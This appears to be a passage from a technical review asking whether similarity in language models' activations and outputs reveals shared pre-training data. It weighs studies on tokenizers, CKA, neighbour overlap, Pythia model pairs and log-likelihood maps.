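Zhou and colleagues also found that models of the same family group together, but this is weak evidence about shared data. Of the 104 models they list, 68 are paired as a base model and its chat or instruction-tuned version, and the two models in each pair share weights. Family members of different sizes don't share weights, but they have several things in common besides data.

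The models cluster by training language, at least on the Chinese pairs. Zhou and colleagues call this a correlation in their results section, but in their introduction they take the clusters as a sign that the mix of languages in the training data influences linguistic similarity.

### What else separates the Chinese clusters

The tokenizer is perhaps the most serious alternative explanation. *TokSuite* (2025) presents 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, and gives examples of developers reusing each other's tokenizers. Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer, and Pythia uses GPT-NeoX-20B's. At least 19 of the 104 models therefore have one of these two tokenizers, both built mainly for English. Such tokenizers often split a Chinese character, which the standard encoding stores as three bytes, into two or three tokens.

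Splitting characters also changes which token is third from the end, where the method reads the activations. One of the ungrammatical Chinese sentences ends with the word for "workplace", the question particle *ma* and a question mark. If each of these is one token and the tokenizer adds no end marker, the third-to-last token is "workplace", but if the tokenizer splits *ma* in two, it is the first half of *ma*. Two groups of tokenizers could therefore lead to two groups of neighbour lists, whatever the models had learned.

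Tokenizers also affect how well a model learns a language. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers 123 models with 54 tokenizers. In its main comparison, all the models had the same architecture, corpus and training budget. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's own training text made the models worse at predicting that language in every case, and the effect tended to be larger for languages with less training text. A tokenizer can therefore weaken a model's Chinese even if the amount of Chinese in the corpus stays the same.

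The developer is a less likely explanation for the two clusters, because each contains models from several developers. The models with Chinese training include Qwen from Alibaba, Yi from 01.AI and BLOOM from the international BigScience project, and the English-only models include some from OpenAI, Meta and EleutherAI. A single company's habits can't explain this split, though they may well contribute to the grouping by family.

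Model size is harder to rule out as an explanation for the clusters, because all 13 models labelled as having fewer than 500 million parameters belong to families trained mainly on English. Depth and width can distort similarity scores, so *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) calls for suitable baselines. But the English-trained families also include GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT-13b, which are as large as most of the Chinese-capable models. If these two fall in the English-only cluster, size alone cannot have produced it.

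Competence in Chinese is another factor. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) treats similarity as tracking both model quality and data exposure, which illustrates how hard the two are to separate. Competence matters especially for the measure used here. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that earlier work found better models to be more similar by neighbour overlap, but only very weakly so by CKA.

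Competence depends on data, since models learn Chinese by training on Chinese text. But if the text affects similarity only by making a model competent, any large Chinese corpus should have about the same effect, and a high overlap would not show which one the model was trained on.

Competence alone might also predict a different pattern. Models that have learned Chinese grammar would overlap with one another, while the rest, which share no such knowledge, would not overlap with any model in particular. A high overlap among the English-only models would instead suggest that they respond to the same surface features, perhaps because of their tokenizers. Zhou and colleagues plot the score of every pair of models but don't give averages for the two clusters. They also don't report how often each model prefers the grammatical Chinese sentence, which would let readers compare models of equal competence.

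Zhou and colleagues' set allows one useful comparison, between three TinyLlama models that have the same depth and width and come from the same project. One is a general version, one is for Chinese, and one is for mathematics and code. If only the Chinese version falls in the cluster of bilingual and multilingual models, neither developer nor size can be the reason. Zhou and colleagues have released the activation differences and similarity scores for all their models, so this comparison requires no new training.

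### A shared language is not a shared corpus

Even if Chinese training text did cause the split, that would not show that activation differences detect a shared corpus. A model can learn how to use *ma* from novels, news or forum posts, because they all follow the same rule. Corpora in one language differ much more in topic and style than in grammar, and minimal pairs are designed to cancel out both topic and style. Activation differences might therefore be good at detecting a shared language but rather poor at telling two English corpora apart.

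High similarity also doesn't require shared text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that were each trained on a single language. The main set comes from the Goldfish family, and each model used from it has 125 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. No two of these models share a corpus, a vocabulary or any weights.

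The researchers gave each model the same sentences in its language and computed CKA for all 36 pairs among nine languages. At the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they matched sentences with the wrong translations. It was 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. CKA was higher for languages with similar syntax and for models that predicted their own languages better.

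This experiment used raw activations for whole sentences. Subtraction within a minimal pair would remove most of the meaning that the translations share, so neighbour overlap might be much lower for activation differences. But the experiment does show that similar activations alone are not evidence of a common corpus.

Three of the 104 models, GPT-Neo-125m, Pythia-160m and GPT-2, would allow a rough test of whether a shared corpus matters within one language. All three have the same depth and width. GPT-Neo and Pythia were trained on the Pile but have different tokenizers, while GPT-Neo and GPT-2 have the same tokenizer but different corpora. If corpus matters more than tokenizer, GPT-Neo should be closer to Pythia than to GPT-2 on the English pairs. A positive result would not settle the matter, because GPT-Neo and Pythia also share a developer, EleutherAI. A negative result would count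 against the idea that the measure mainly tracks the corpus.

### No other measure to compare with

Zhou and colleagues applied only one measure to their 104 models, so their results cannot show that activation differences reflect training data better than raw activation overlap, weight similarity or output divergence do. The grouping by family is not unique to activation differences, since log-likelihood vectors also produce it.

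Fine grammatical contrasts may be more revealing than ordinary text. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested how far 16 models agree on which sentences are close together and which are far apart. They ranked the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model, then correlated the rankings between models. On web text, the correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours.

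Wu and Khosla also tried groups of 50 sentences with the same syntactic form but different words. Within these groups the correlation averaged 0.33, compared with 0.48 for a more varied set of sentences. The models thus agreed less about fine distinctions, and differences in training data may be easier to see there. But the disagreement could equally come from the seed. They did not vary the training data or the seed alone, so their results don't separate the two effects.

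### Pairs with a set share of common data

More direct evidence comes from experiments that control what two models have in common. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of models on datasets of equal size that shared a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of their contents. The two datasets come from the same source even when $\alpha=0$, so the experiment tests the effect of shared documents separately from that of language and genre.

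For text, they used nanoGPT, a small GPT-style transformer, with a 256-token context. They divided each corpus into 80 equal blocks and assigned them to the two models in a pair. They trained one series of pairs on Shakespeare and another on TinyStories, using six seeds for each series. In both series, CKA rose steadily as the fraction of shared training data increased, both on held-out text from the same corpus and on Wikipedia text that neither model had trained on.

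In another experiment, the researchers trained each language model on up to three corpora and varied how many corpora two models shared. CKA again rose with the overlap. This result is less specific, because models that share more corpora also share more kinds of text, such as computer code or textbook prose.

The image experiments used ten seeds for each setting. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, was trained on the photograph collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For all three, CKA increased with the proportion of training images the models had in common. The trend was less consistent for a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Li and colleagues suspect that their autoencoder was too small to learn rich representations.

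They also kept the images identical and changed only the labels. Each image contained a digit and a shape, and each model had to recognise the digit, the shape, the colour or some combination. The more two models' tasks overlapped, the higher their CKA. Similar tasks can therefore make activations more similar, even when the images are the same. Nearly all language models are pre-trained to predict the next token, which may be one reason why they resemble each other without sharing a corpus.

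To compare these influences, Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the degree of overlap and the CKA score. The results were 0.360 for data, 0.566 for task and 0.747 for both together. Mutual information measures how predictably CKA depends on the overlap, not how much CKA changes, so we can't conclude from these results that the task has a larger effect than the data. The task figure also comes only from image classifiers on a specially made dataset, which further limits the comparison.

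The language experiments are the best evidence that shared documents make activations more similar, but the models may have trained on each document far more often than a large model does. With the published settings, a full training run covers up to 164 million tokens, and Shakespeare wrote fewer than a million words, so a model could train on its share of the plays more than a hundred times. Large models train on most of their corpus about once, so any single document should influence them much less.

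The paper also does not specify whether the two models in a pair start from the same random weights. If they do, a pair with $\alpha=1$ may end up nearly identical for that reason. Both models always have the same architecture, so the experiments do not test whether the effect of shared data is visible across architectures. CKA on raw activations is also a different measure from neighbour overlap on activation differences.

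### Different corpora under one recipe

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) changed the whole corpus instead of a fraction of it. Parra trained 25 models with the design of the smallest GPT-2, using five seeds for each of five corpora and the same tokenizer and training recipe for all. The corpora were TinyStories, Python programs, C functions, the same C functions in assembly code, and the same functions in machine code. Parra then ran every model on 243 English sentences and computed CKA between models. The table shows averages over the last eight of the twelve layers.

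| Models compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| TinyStories, different seeds | 0.90 |
| Machine code, different seeds | 0.86 |
| C, different seeds | 0.81 |
| Python, different seeds | 0.71 |
| Assembly, different seeds | 0.69 |
| Untrained, different seeds | 0.67 |
| C and assembly | 0.62 |
| TinyStories and code models | About 0.51 |
| Python and C | 0.50 |
| Python and machine code | 0.23 |

Models trained on the same corpus have more similar activations than models trained on different corpora, and neither tokenizer nor architecture can explain the gap. By this measure, two models trained on different corpora are less alike than two untrained models, so training on different kinds of text can make the activations of models with the same design less similar.

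But these corpora differ far more than two collections of English web pages would. The number of training passes also varied, from 0.35 over the assembly code to 6.8 over the Python files, which included many duplicates. And CKA can be high for uninteresting reasons. On English text, the activations of the models trained on machine code vary along only about three directions, which makes it easier for those models to score as similar. Parra's result shows that activations reflect the kind of training text, but not that they reflect the particular documents.

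### The same corpus with different seeds

The PolyPythias, by contrast, vary the seed and keep the corpus fixed. Van der Wal and colleagues tested these models for linguistic information using probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations. The seven tasks included identifying parts of speech, finding which word depends on which, and recognising names. They conclude that representations remain similar across seeds, because the probes reached similar scores and improved at about the same points in training.

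Equal probe scores are a weaker kind of similarity than neighbour overlap. A probe finds whichever directions are useful in one model, so two models could arrange nouns and verbs differently and still get the same score. The researchers also compared directions by measuring the angle between the subspaces that the probes relied on, but they did this only for successive checkpoints of a single run, not for runs with different seeds.

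The runs also share more than their corpus, so to show that the shared data explains their similar scores, one would have to show that similar models trained on other English corpora score less alike. Such models might well score just as alike on tasks as basic as identifying verbs.

### Architecture and data source

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, August 2026) is an apparent counterexample. It reports that architecture predicts the similarity of middle-layer activations better than training organisation or data source does. It compares four models. Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B read text from left to right, as most language models do. The fourth is the encoder of FLAN-T5, in which every token can attend to tokens on both sides.

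CKA ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 between the three left-to-right models and was at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. Neighbour overlap ranged from 0.19 to 0.43 between the left-to-right models and from 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5, so the two ranges mostly coincided. Cárdenas Piepereit calls the neighbour-overlap evidence inconclusive.

The CKA result is also fragile. Only one model has a different architecture, and it was also trained on a different task. For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, CKA in the middle layers was about 0.014 after training but above 0.8 for untrained versions. A few very large activation values probably distorted it. Neighbour overlap was higher for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06), as one would hope.

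More fundamentally, the four models come from four different developers, and no pair was chosen for sharing a corpus. The study can compare pairs that share a type of architecture with pairs that don't, but it has no same-data pairs to compare with the rest. It therefore provides some evidence that architecture matters, but almost none about whether it matters more than data.

### The experiment that nobody has published

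No published study appears to apply the minimal-pair measure to models that differ only in their corpus. A small study could split an English corpus into two random halves, train several models with different seeds on each half, and compute neighbour overlap on BLiMP. If models trained on the same half overlap more than models trained on different halves, the measure responds to shared documents. If the two averages are equal, it responds at most to the language and the general kind of text. Adding models trained on a different English corpus would show whether it responds to the kind of text or at most to the language.

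Parra's 25 models are public and would allow a rougher version now, with the tokenizer and architecture already fixed, but they are not very competent. The one TinyStories model that Parra tested on BLiMP picked the grammatical sentence 64% of the time, while the models trained on code did so 53 to 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A gap in overlap between the English and code models could just mean that only the English ones had learned some grammar.

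## Do outputs track shared pre-training data?

There is a simple reason to expect that they do. Pre-training adjusts a model's probabilities to lower its average loss on the corpus. If $p$ is the distribution that the corpus comes from and $q$ is the model's distribution, this loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\log q(x)\big]=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the corpus, so training can lower the loss only by bringing $q$ closer to $p$. The outputs of two models trained on the same corpus therefore move towards the same target, whatever their starting weights, but the weights themselves have no comparable shared target.

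It is less clear how much of this is visible in trained models. Most English corpora set nearly the same target for ordinary sentences. For example, "are" is a likely next word after "The keys to the cabinet" in all of them. Models also fall short of the target by an amount that depends on their size and seed. Outputs can therefore show the effect of training data only on text where the corpora differ, and only if that effect is larger than the variation between training runs.

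### Three Pythia pairs

Wu and colleagues make the most direct comparison. Their measure, top-token overlap, counts how many next tokens two models share among the 20 that each ranks highest. They sorted pairs of models by documented relationship and averaged the overlap within each group. The corrected score subtracts the overlap that remains when the two models answer different prompts. All the values in the table come from a layer shortly before the output.

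| Relationship | Pairs | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia models of different sizes, same data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| The same three sizes, trained on the deduplicated Pile | 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| R1 student and its parent | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None on record | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The Pythia models in the first row have 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. They were trained on the same text in the same order but share no weights, and their overlap is more than twice that of models with no documented relationship. It is also higher than the overlap between fine-tuned models and the models they started from.

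That second result depends on which models are in the fine-tuned group. The group consists of three R1 students, which DeepSeek trained heavily on R1's outputs, and their scores range from 0.29 to 0.57. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version, an example of milder fine-tuning, have an overlap of 0.81, but the counts in the table imply that Wu and colleagues placed this pair under "same family". Moving it to the fine-tuned group would raise that group's average to about 0.50, slightly above the Pythia pairs. Shared data thus seems to make outputs about as similar as inherited weights do after heavy retraining, but less similar than inherited weights do after ordinary fine-tuning.

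The main category also contains only three pairs, from three models. The published confidence intervals, within 0.013 of each average, account for variation in the choice of prompts but not of models. The three models share a tokenizer, a developer and a training recipe as well as a corpus, so comparing them alone cannot show that the corpus is responsible.

### Other models trained on the Pile

To separate these causes, Wu and colleagues compared the Pythia models with other models trained on the Pile. This time they read the tokens from the final output, where the scores for same-data pairs are higher.

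| Compared with Pythia | Main difference from Pythia | Pairs | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Pythia sizes | Size only | 3 | 0.43 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Separate project at the same organisation | 3 | 0.43 |
| RWKV-4-Pile | Recurrent network, not a transformer | 6 | 0.43 |
| Cerebras-GPT | Organisation, tokenizer and recipe | 12 | 0.35 |
| Models with no documented relationship | – | 6 | 0.15 |

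Changing the architecture has no visible effect on the score. When the organisation, tokenizer and recipe all change together, the score falls by 0.08 but remains more than twice the baseline. Part of that drop is probably an artefact of the different tokenizers, which the correction does not remove.

No model in the table shares only its corpus with Pythia. Cerebras-GPT is also a transformer, and RWKV probably uses the same tokenizer as Pythia. Wu and colleagues call RWKV's tokenizer different in one passage but count it among the same-tokenizer comparisons in another. Together, though, the comparisons cover the main alternative explanations.

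Being base models is not enough to explain why the Pile-trained models give similar answers. Wu and colleagues checked whether older base models give similar answers in general, since the Pile-trained models are all base models of roughly the same age, while most of the 32 models in the main comparison are newer and post-trained. GPT-2-XL, OPT-6.7B and OLMo-2-7B had an average raw overlap of 0.23 with each other and with base models from other suites.

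The individual scores are weaker evidence against age as an explanation. The highest were 0.40 between GPT-2 and OPT and 0.34 to 0.37 between OPT and the Pythia models, while scores between Qwen and Pythia base models were only 0.14 to 0.18. Wu and colleagues attribute the high scores to overlapping corpora. But GPT-2, OPT and Pythia are also closer to each other in age and ability than any of them is to Qwen2.5, and GPT-2 and OPT share a tokenizer. The score between GPT-2 and Pythia would help separate the effect of age from that of shared data, because the two are comparable in age but learned from different corpora. The paper does not list that score, though it is evidently not among the highest.

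### The order of the data

The Pythia models were trained on text in the same order. If that order affects which tokens a model ranks highest, it could account for part of the high overlap among the Pythia models.

EleutherAI trained a second Pythia suite on a deduplicated version of the Pile, so its models saw much the same documents as the first suite's but in a different order. Within each suite, all models saw the data in the same order. Pairs of models of different sizes have an average overlap of 0.463 when they come from the same suite and 0.462 when they come from different suites, so the order of the data makes no detectable difference.

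The cross-suite pairs of equal size score higher, at 0.51. Wu and colleagues attribute this to size, although the two models in such a pair might also share their random starting weights. Models of different sizes cannot share starting weights, so the conclusion about order is based only on pairs of different sizes.

### Similar before they know anything

Wu and colleagues tested whether shared knowledge explains the Pythia result by following the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models through training. They measured knowledge with 121 of their prompts that have a clear factual answer, and counted an answer as known if it appeared among the top 20 tokens.

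After 1,000 steps, or 0.7% of training, the models answered only 2% of the questions correctly, but their corrected overlap had already reached 0.25. It peaked at 0.43 around step 8,000 and fell to 0.34 by the end of training. Their overlap with Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 throughout.

The overlap appears before factual knowledge does, so that knowledge cannot explain it. The comparison with Qwen does not show that training on the Pile explains it either, because a barely trained model will differ from any fully trained one. Two models at the same early stage might produce similar lists of common words and phrases even if they were trained on entirely different corpora. A fairer baseline would be a model equally early in training, with the same architecture and tokenizer but a different corpus.

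Wu and colleagues also ran a regression across the main set of 32 models:

$$S = \beta_0+\beta_1\,[\text{same group}]+\beta_2\,\Delta C+\beta_3\,|\Delta\log P|$$

Here $S$ is the corrected overlap, $\Delta C$ is the gap between two models in the share of factual prompts they can answer, and $P$ is the number of parameters. Belonging to the same lineage group raises the overlap by 0.103 after controlling for the other two factors. A $\Delta C$ of ten percentage points lowers it by about 0.024. Ability therefore affects the overlap, but it does not account for the similarity within groups.

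This result concerns lineage groups, such as Qwen3 or Gemma 2, not shared data. Of the 45 pairs within a group, only three are the Pythia pairs. Most of the others are pairs of Qwen models, which share a developer, a tokenizer and, in some cases, weights.

The same applies to a test by layer depth, in which the overlap separated lineage groups better near the output (an AUC of 0.90) than a quarter of the way through the layers (0.72). For shared data, there are only two depths to compare. The Pythia pairs score 0.35 shortly before the output and 0.43 at the output, which fits the trend but hardly establishes it.

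Even with better controls, no score computed from outputs can distinguish two histories that lead to the same outputs, as Wu and colleagues point out. GPT-2 and OPT, which have separate weights, score 0.40, almost the same as the R1 students and their parents. Wu and colleagues conclude that output similarity can reveal overlapping training data but not whether one model inherited weights from another. By the same logic, a high score cannot prove overlapping data if a common tokenizer and similar ability can also produce it. Evidence of overlap has to come from comparisons like the one with Cerebras-GPT.

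### Why Pile-trained models stand out on the map

The map of 1,018 models gives a second kind of evidence, because its test passages come from the Pile and some of the models were trained on it. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* ranks models both by average log-likelihood on these passages and by average score on six benchmarks. Most models rank about the same on both. The models that predict the passages much better than their benchmark scores suggest lie in the same regions of the map as the models whose published descriptions mention the Pile.

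The paper calls this data leakage, which suggests that the models had memorised the passages, but memorisation may not have been necessary. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a separate 160-million-parameter model on each of seven English web corpora, using 3.2 billion tokens per model. They then measured perplexity on held-out passages from each corpus. The table shows three of the seven corpora, and lower numbers mean better predictions.

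| Unseen text from | Model trained on C4 | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | **30.5** | 34.2 | 41.2 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | **34.4** | 41.4 |
| DCLM | 54.8 | 53.1 | **32.3** |

On all seven corpora, the best model was the one trained on that corpus. The corpora come from the same public archive of web pages and differ mainly in how their makers extracted and filtered the text. For a 200-token passage from C4, the log-likelihood under the C4 model is about 23 nats higher than under the FineWeb model. For a passage of the same length from DCLM, the DCLM model's advantage over the FineWeb model is about 99 nats. For comparison, the log-likelihood differences between Llama-3-8B and its fine-tuned version Hermes-2-Theta have a standard deviation of about 21 nats.

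Some of what the models learn about their corpus is superficial. DCLM's text extraction often puts a blank line between sentences, which a model can learn to expect. Mansour and Heckel also trained a classifier to tell C4 passages from FineWeb passages. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 63% for two machine learning researchers. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting lowered the classifier's accuracy to 72%, so the corpora must also differ in vocabulary and subject matter. These differences carry over into generated text, where a classifier trained on the original corpora can also identify which corpus a model learned from.

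The Pile is a more distinctive mixture than any of these web corpora because it includes biomedical papers, computer code and company emails. A model trained on it should predict these kinds of text well, even passages it never saw. Some of the advantage on the map may still come from memorised text. Separating these effects would require testing on passages that come from the same sources but are not in the Pile.

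How visible the advantage is depends on the version of the map. The published one uses log-likelihood vectors before centring, where the squared distance between two models has two parts:

$$\|\ell_i-\ell_j\|^2=\|q_i-q_j\|^2+N(\bar\ell_i-\bar\ell_j)^2$$

The first part gives the estimated KL divergence. The second depends only on the models' average log-likelihoods $\bar\ell$. If a model's log-likelihood rises by the same amount on every passage, its distance from the other models changes only through the second part, which centring removes.

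But training on the Pile is unlikely to help equally on every passage. Suppose it adds 60 nats on half the passages and nothing on the rest. Centring removes the average gain of 30 nats, but the gains still vary around that average with a variance of 900. The estimated divergence from an otherwise identical model is then 450 nats per text, or 0.67 bits per byte. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* argues that the centred vectors withstand contamination, in the sense that the formula for KL divergence stays valid. However, the pattern across texts still indicates how familiar a model is with the Pile. A linear model could predict the average log-likelihood from the centred vectors with a correlation of 0.994, even though centring had removed that average.

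The map can show shared pre-training data only for the corpus that supplied its texts. Two models trained on the same Japanese corpus would be no more alike on the Pile's passages than any similar pair. To test whether two models share a suspected corpus, one can draw the map's texts from that corpus. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* applies a similar idea to post-training and computes maps on the instruction sets Tulu 3 and Infinity-Instruct, which some of the models had trained on.

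### The same phases on different corpora

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that models trained on different corpora mostly develop similarly, though one might expect them to differ if outputs follow the corpus. They examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included transformers and two other architectures, RWKV and Mamba.

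For tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences, they tried to predict each model's log-probability from three simple quantities. One is how common the word is. Another is how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. The third is its 5-gram probability, which is how often the word follows the four words before it:

$$\hat p(w_5\mid w_1w_2w_3w_4)=\frac{\text{count}(w_1w_2w_3w_4w_5)}{\text{count}(w_1w_2w_3w_4)}$$

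If the five-word sequence never occurs in the corpus, the estimate falls back on shorter sequences, at a penalty.

All the models went through the same phases, though the timing differed. At first their predictions followed word frequency. Then the influence of frequency fell while that of the 5-grams rose, and later both levelled off. Together, the three quantities explained 86 to 98% of the variation in log-probability at the peak, depending on the model, and at least half of it from then on.

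In the check most relevant to shared data, Michaelov and colleagues swapped the corpora, using word counts from OpenWebText to predict the outputs of models trained on the Pile, and counts from the Pile to predict the outputs of models trained on OpenWebText. The fit barely changed, so where the models' word-level predictions follow simple statistics, those statistics are common to both English corpora.

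They also trained 18 small models on OpenWebText, six for each of three architectures, all with the same tokenizer. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of these models at the same step correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. There is no matching figure for models trained on different corpora, so we can't tell how much of this correlation comes from shared data. Common statistics could produce much of it. If the same weighted combination of frequency, 5-grams and meaning explains 90% of the variation in each of two models' log-probabilities, those log-probabilities correlate at 0.9 even when the remaining variation is unrelated.

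None of this contradicts the TokenPrint result, because the two studies use different kinds of text. Michaelov and colleagues excluded sentences with capitalised words after the first, which removes nearly all names. Many of TokenPrint's prompts are answered with a name, such as that of a capital, a ruler or an author, and others with a scientific fact or the next piece of a computer program. Two corpora will be similar in which words follow "as soon as", but may differ a good deal in how often they mention a country such as Bhutan.

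The phases make the early overlap between the Pythia models harder to interpret, because at step 1,000 a model's predictions still depend heavily on short word sequences, which any large English corpus would supply. One of the 18 small models would provide the missing baseline, since it has Pythia's architecture and tokenizer but was trained on OpenWebText, and its checkpoints are public. If an early Pythia model overlaps with it as much as with another early Pythia model, the rise to 0.25 has little to do with the Pile.

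The phases may also explain why the overlap falls later in training. Larger models move further from simple word frequencies than smaller ones do, so the outputs of two sizes of Pythia should become less similar even though both train on the same text.

### Probabilities on minimal pairs

Minimal pairs allow a comparison of outputs that parallels the one Zhou and colleagues made for activations. Instead of subtracting two activations, one subtracts two log-probabilities:

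$$\Delta = \log p(x^+)-\log p(x^-)$$

A positive value means the model prefers the grammatical sentence. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, computed this value for 21 open models and correlated the values between every two models. They used 294 English sentence pairs, mostly from BLiMP and examples in a linguistics journal, on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

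They then compared each kind of model pair with a model matched against itself, where the correlation is 1. The correlation was significantly lower for base models and their instruction-tuned versions, members of the same family, and unrelated models. "Seed variants", which are trained on the same data with different seeds, were the only pairs whose correlation was not significantly below 1 ($p=0.27$). This suggests that they have practically the same grammatical preferences.

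However, the seed variants share most of a training run, not just their data. Song and colleagues describe them at one point as different random initialisations, but they are versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. According to the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), only the last stage of training was repeated, with different data orders. Three copies of the 7-billion-parameter model started from the same weights, after a common run of 3.9 trillion tokens, and each trained on another 50 billion, so they share about 99% of their training. The final OLMo 2 model, which Song and colleagues also count as a variant, is an average of these copies.

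The variants are therefore closely related, so it is no surprise that their outputs match. This result is evidence about models with common weights, and does not show how closely the outputs of two separately trained models would match. Even for the variants, the lack of a significant difference across only about a dozen pairs would not show that they are identical. The PolyPythias would be suitable for testing separately trained models, since their seeds govern the whole training run. Their outputs are close on passages from the Pile, with a median divergence of 0.12 bits per byte, but a small divergence over whole passages does not guarantee the same preference between two nearly identical sentences.

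### Where the corpus decides and where the run does

Models that do about equally well overall can still differ in specific skills depending on their training corpus. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares small models trained on text from Britannica with matching models trained on the 2026 corpus of BabyLM, a competition for training on limited amounts of text. In the main comparisons, the Britannica models were better at tracking the state of objects in a story, the BabyLM models were better at BLiMP, and the two were practically tied on a test of basic world knowledge. Some of the models were distilled from two teachers, and replacing one teacher with a model of a different design changed the BLiMP score by less than 0.7 points, which was less than the effect of the corpus.

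By contrast, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a study of 150 models, that refusal patterns follow the individual training run far more than the data recipe. The correlation was 0.984 for the same run, 0.811 for the same recipe and 0.779 for different recipes.

The training loss may explain the contrast, though nobody has tested this directly. Pre-training rewards a model for matching its corpus on text that resembles the corpus. On such text, outputs clearly reflect the training data. A model predicts unseen passages from its own corpus unusually well, and its writing contains traces of that corpus. The top-ranked answers to factual prompts probably reflect the data too, since models trained on the Pile agree across organisations and architectures. When a prompt resembles nothing in the corpus, the loss hardly constrains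 the answer, so chance events in the training run have more influence on it.

Outputs can also fail to show which corpus a model was trained on because the corpora are similar. Word frequencies and common phrases are much the same in the Pile and OpenWebText, so a model's predictions for ordinary words are weak evidence of which one it was trained on. The same may be true of grammatical preferences, because the rules of English do not change from one corpus to another. However, the Britannica and BabyLM models have different BLiMP scores, which suggests that the corpus affects how well a model learns those rules when there is little training text.
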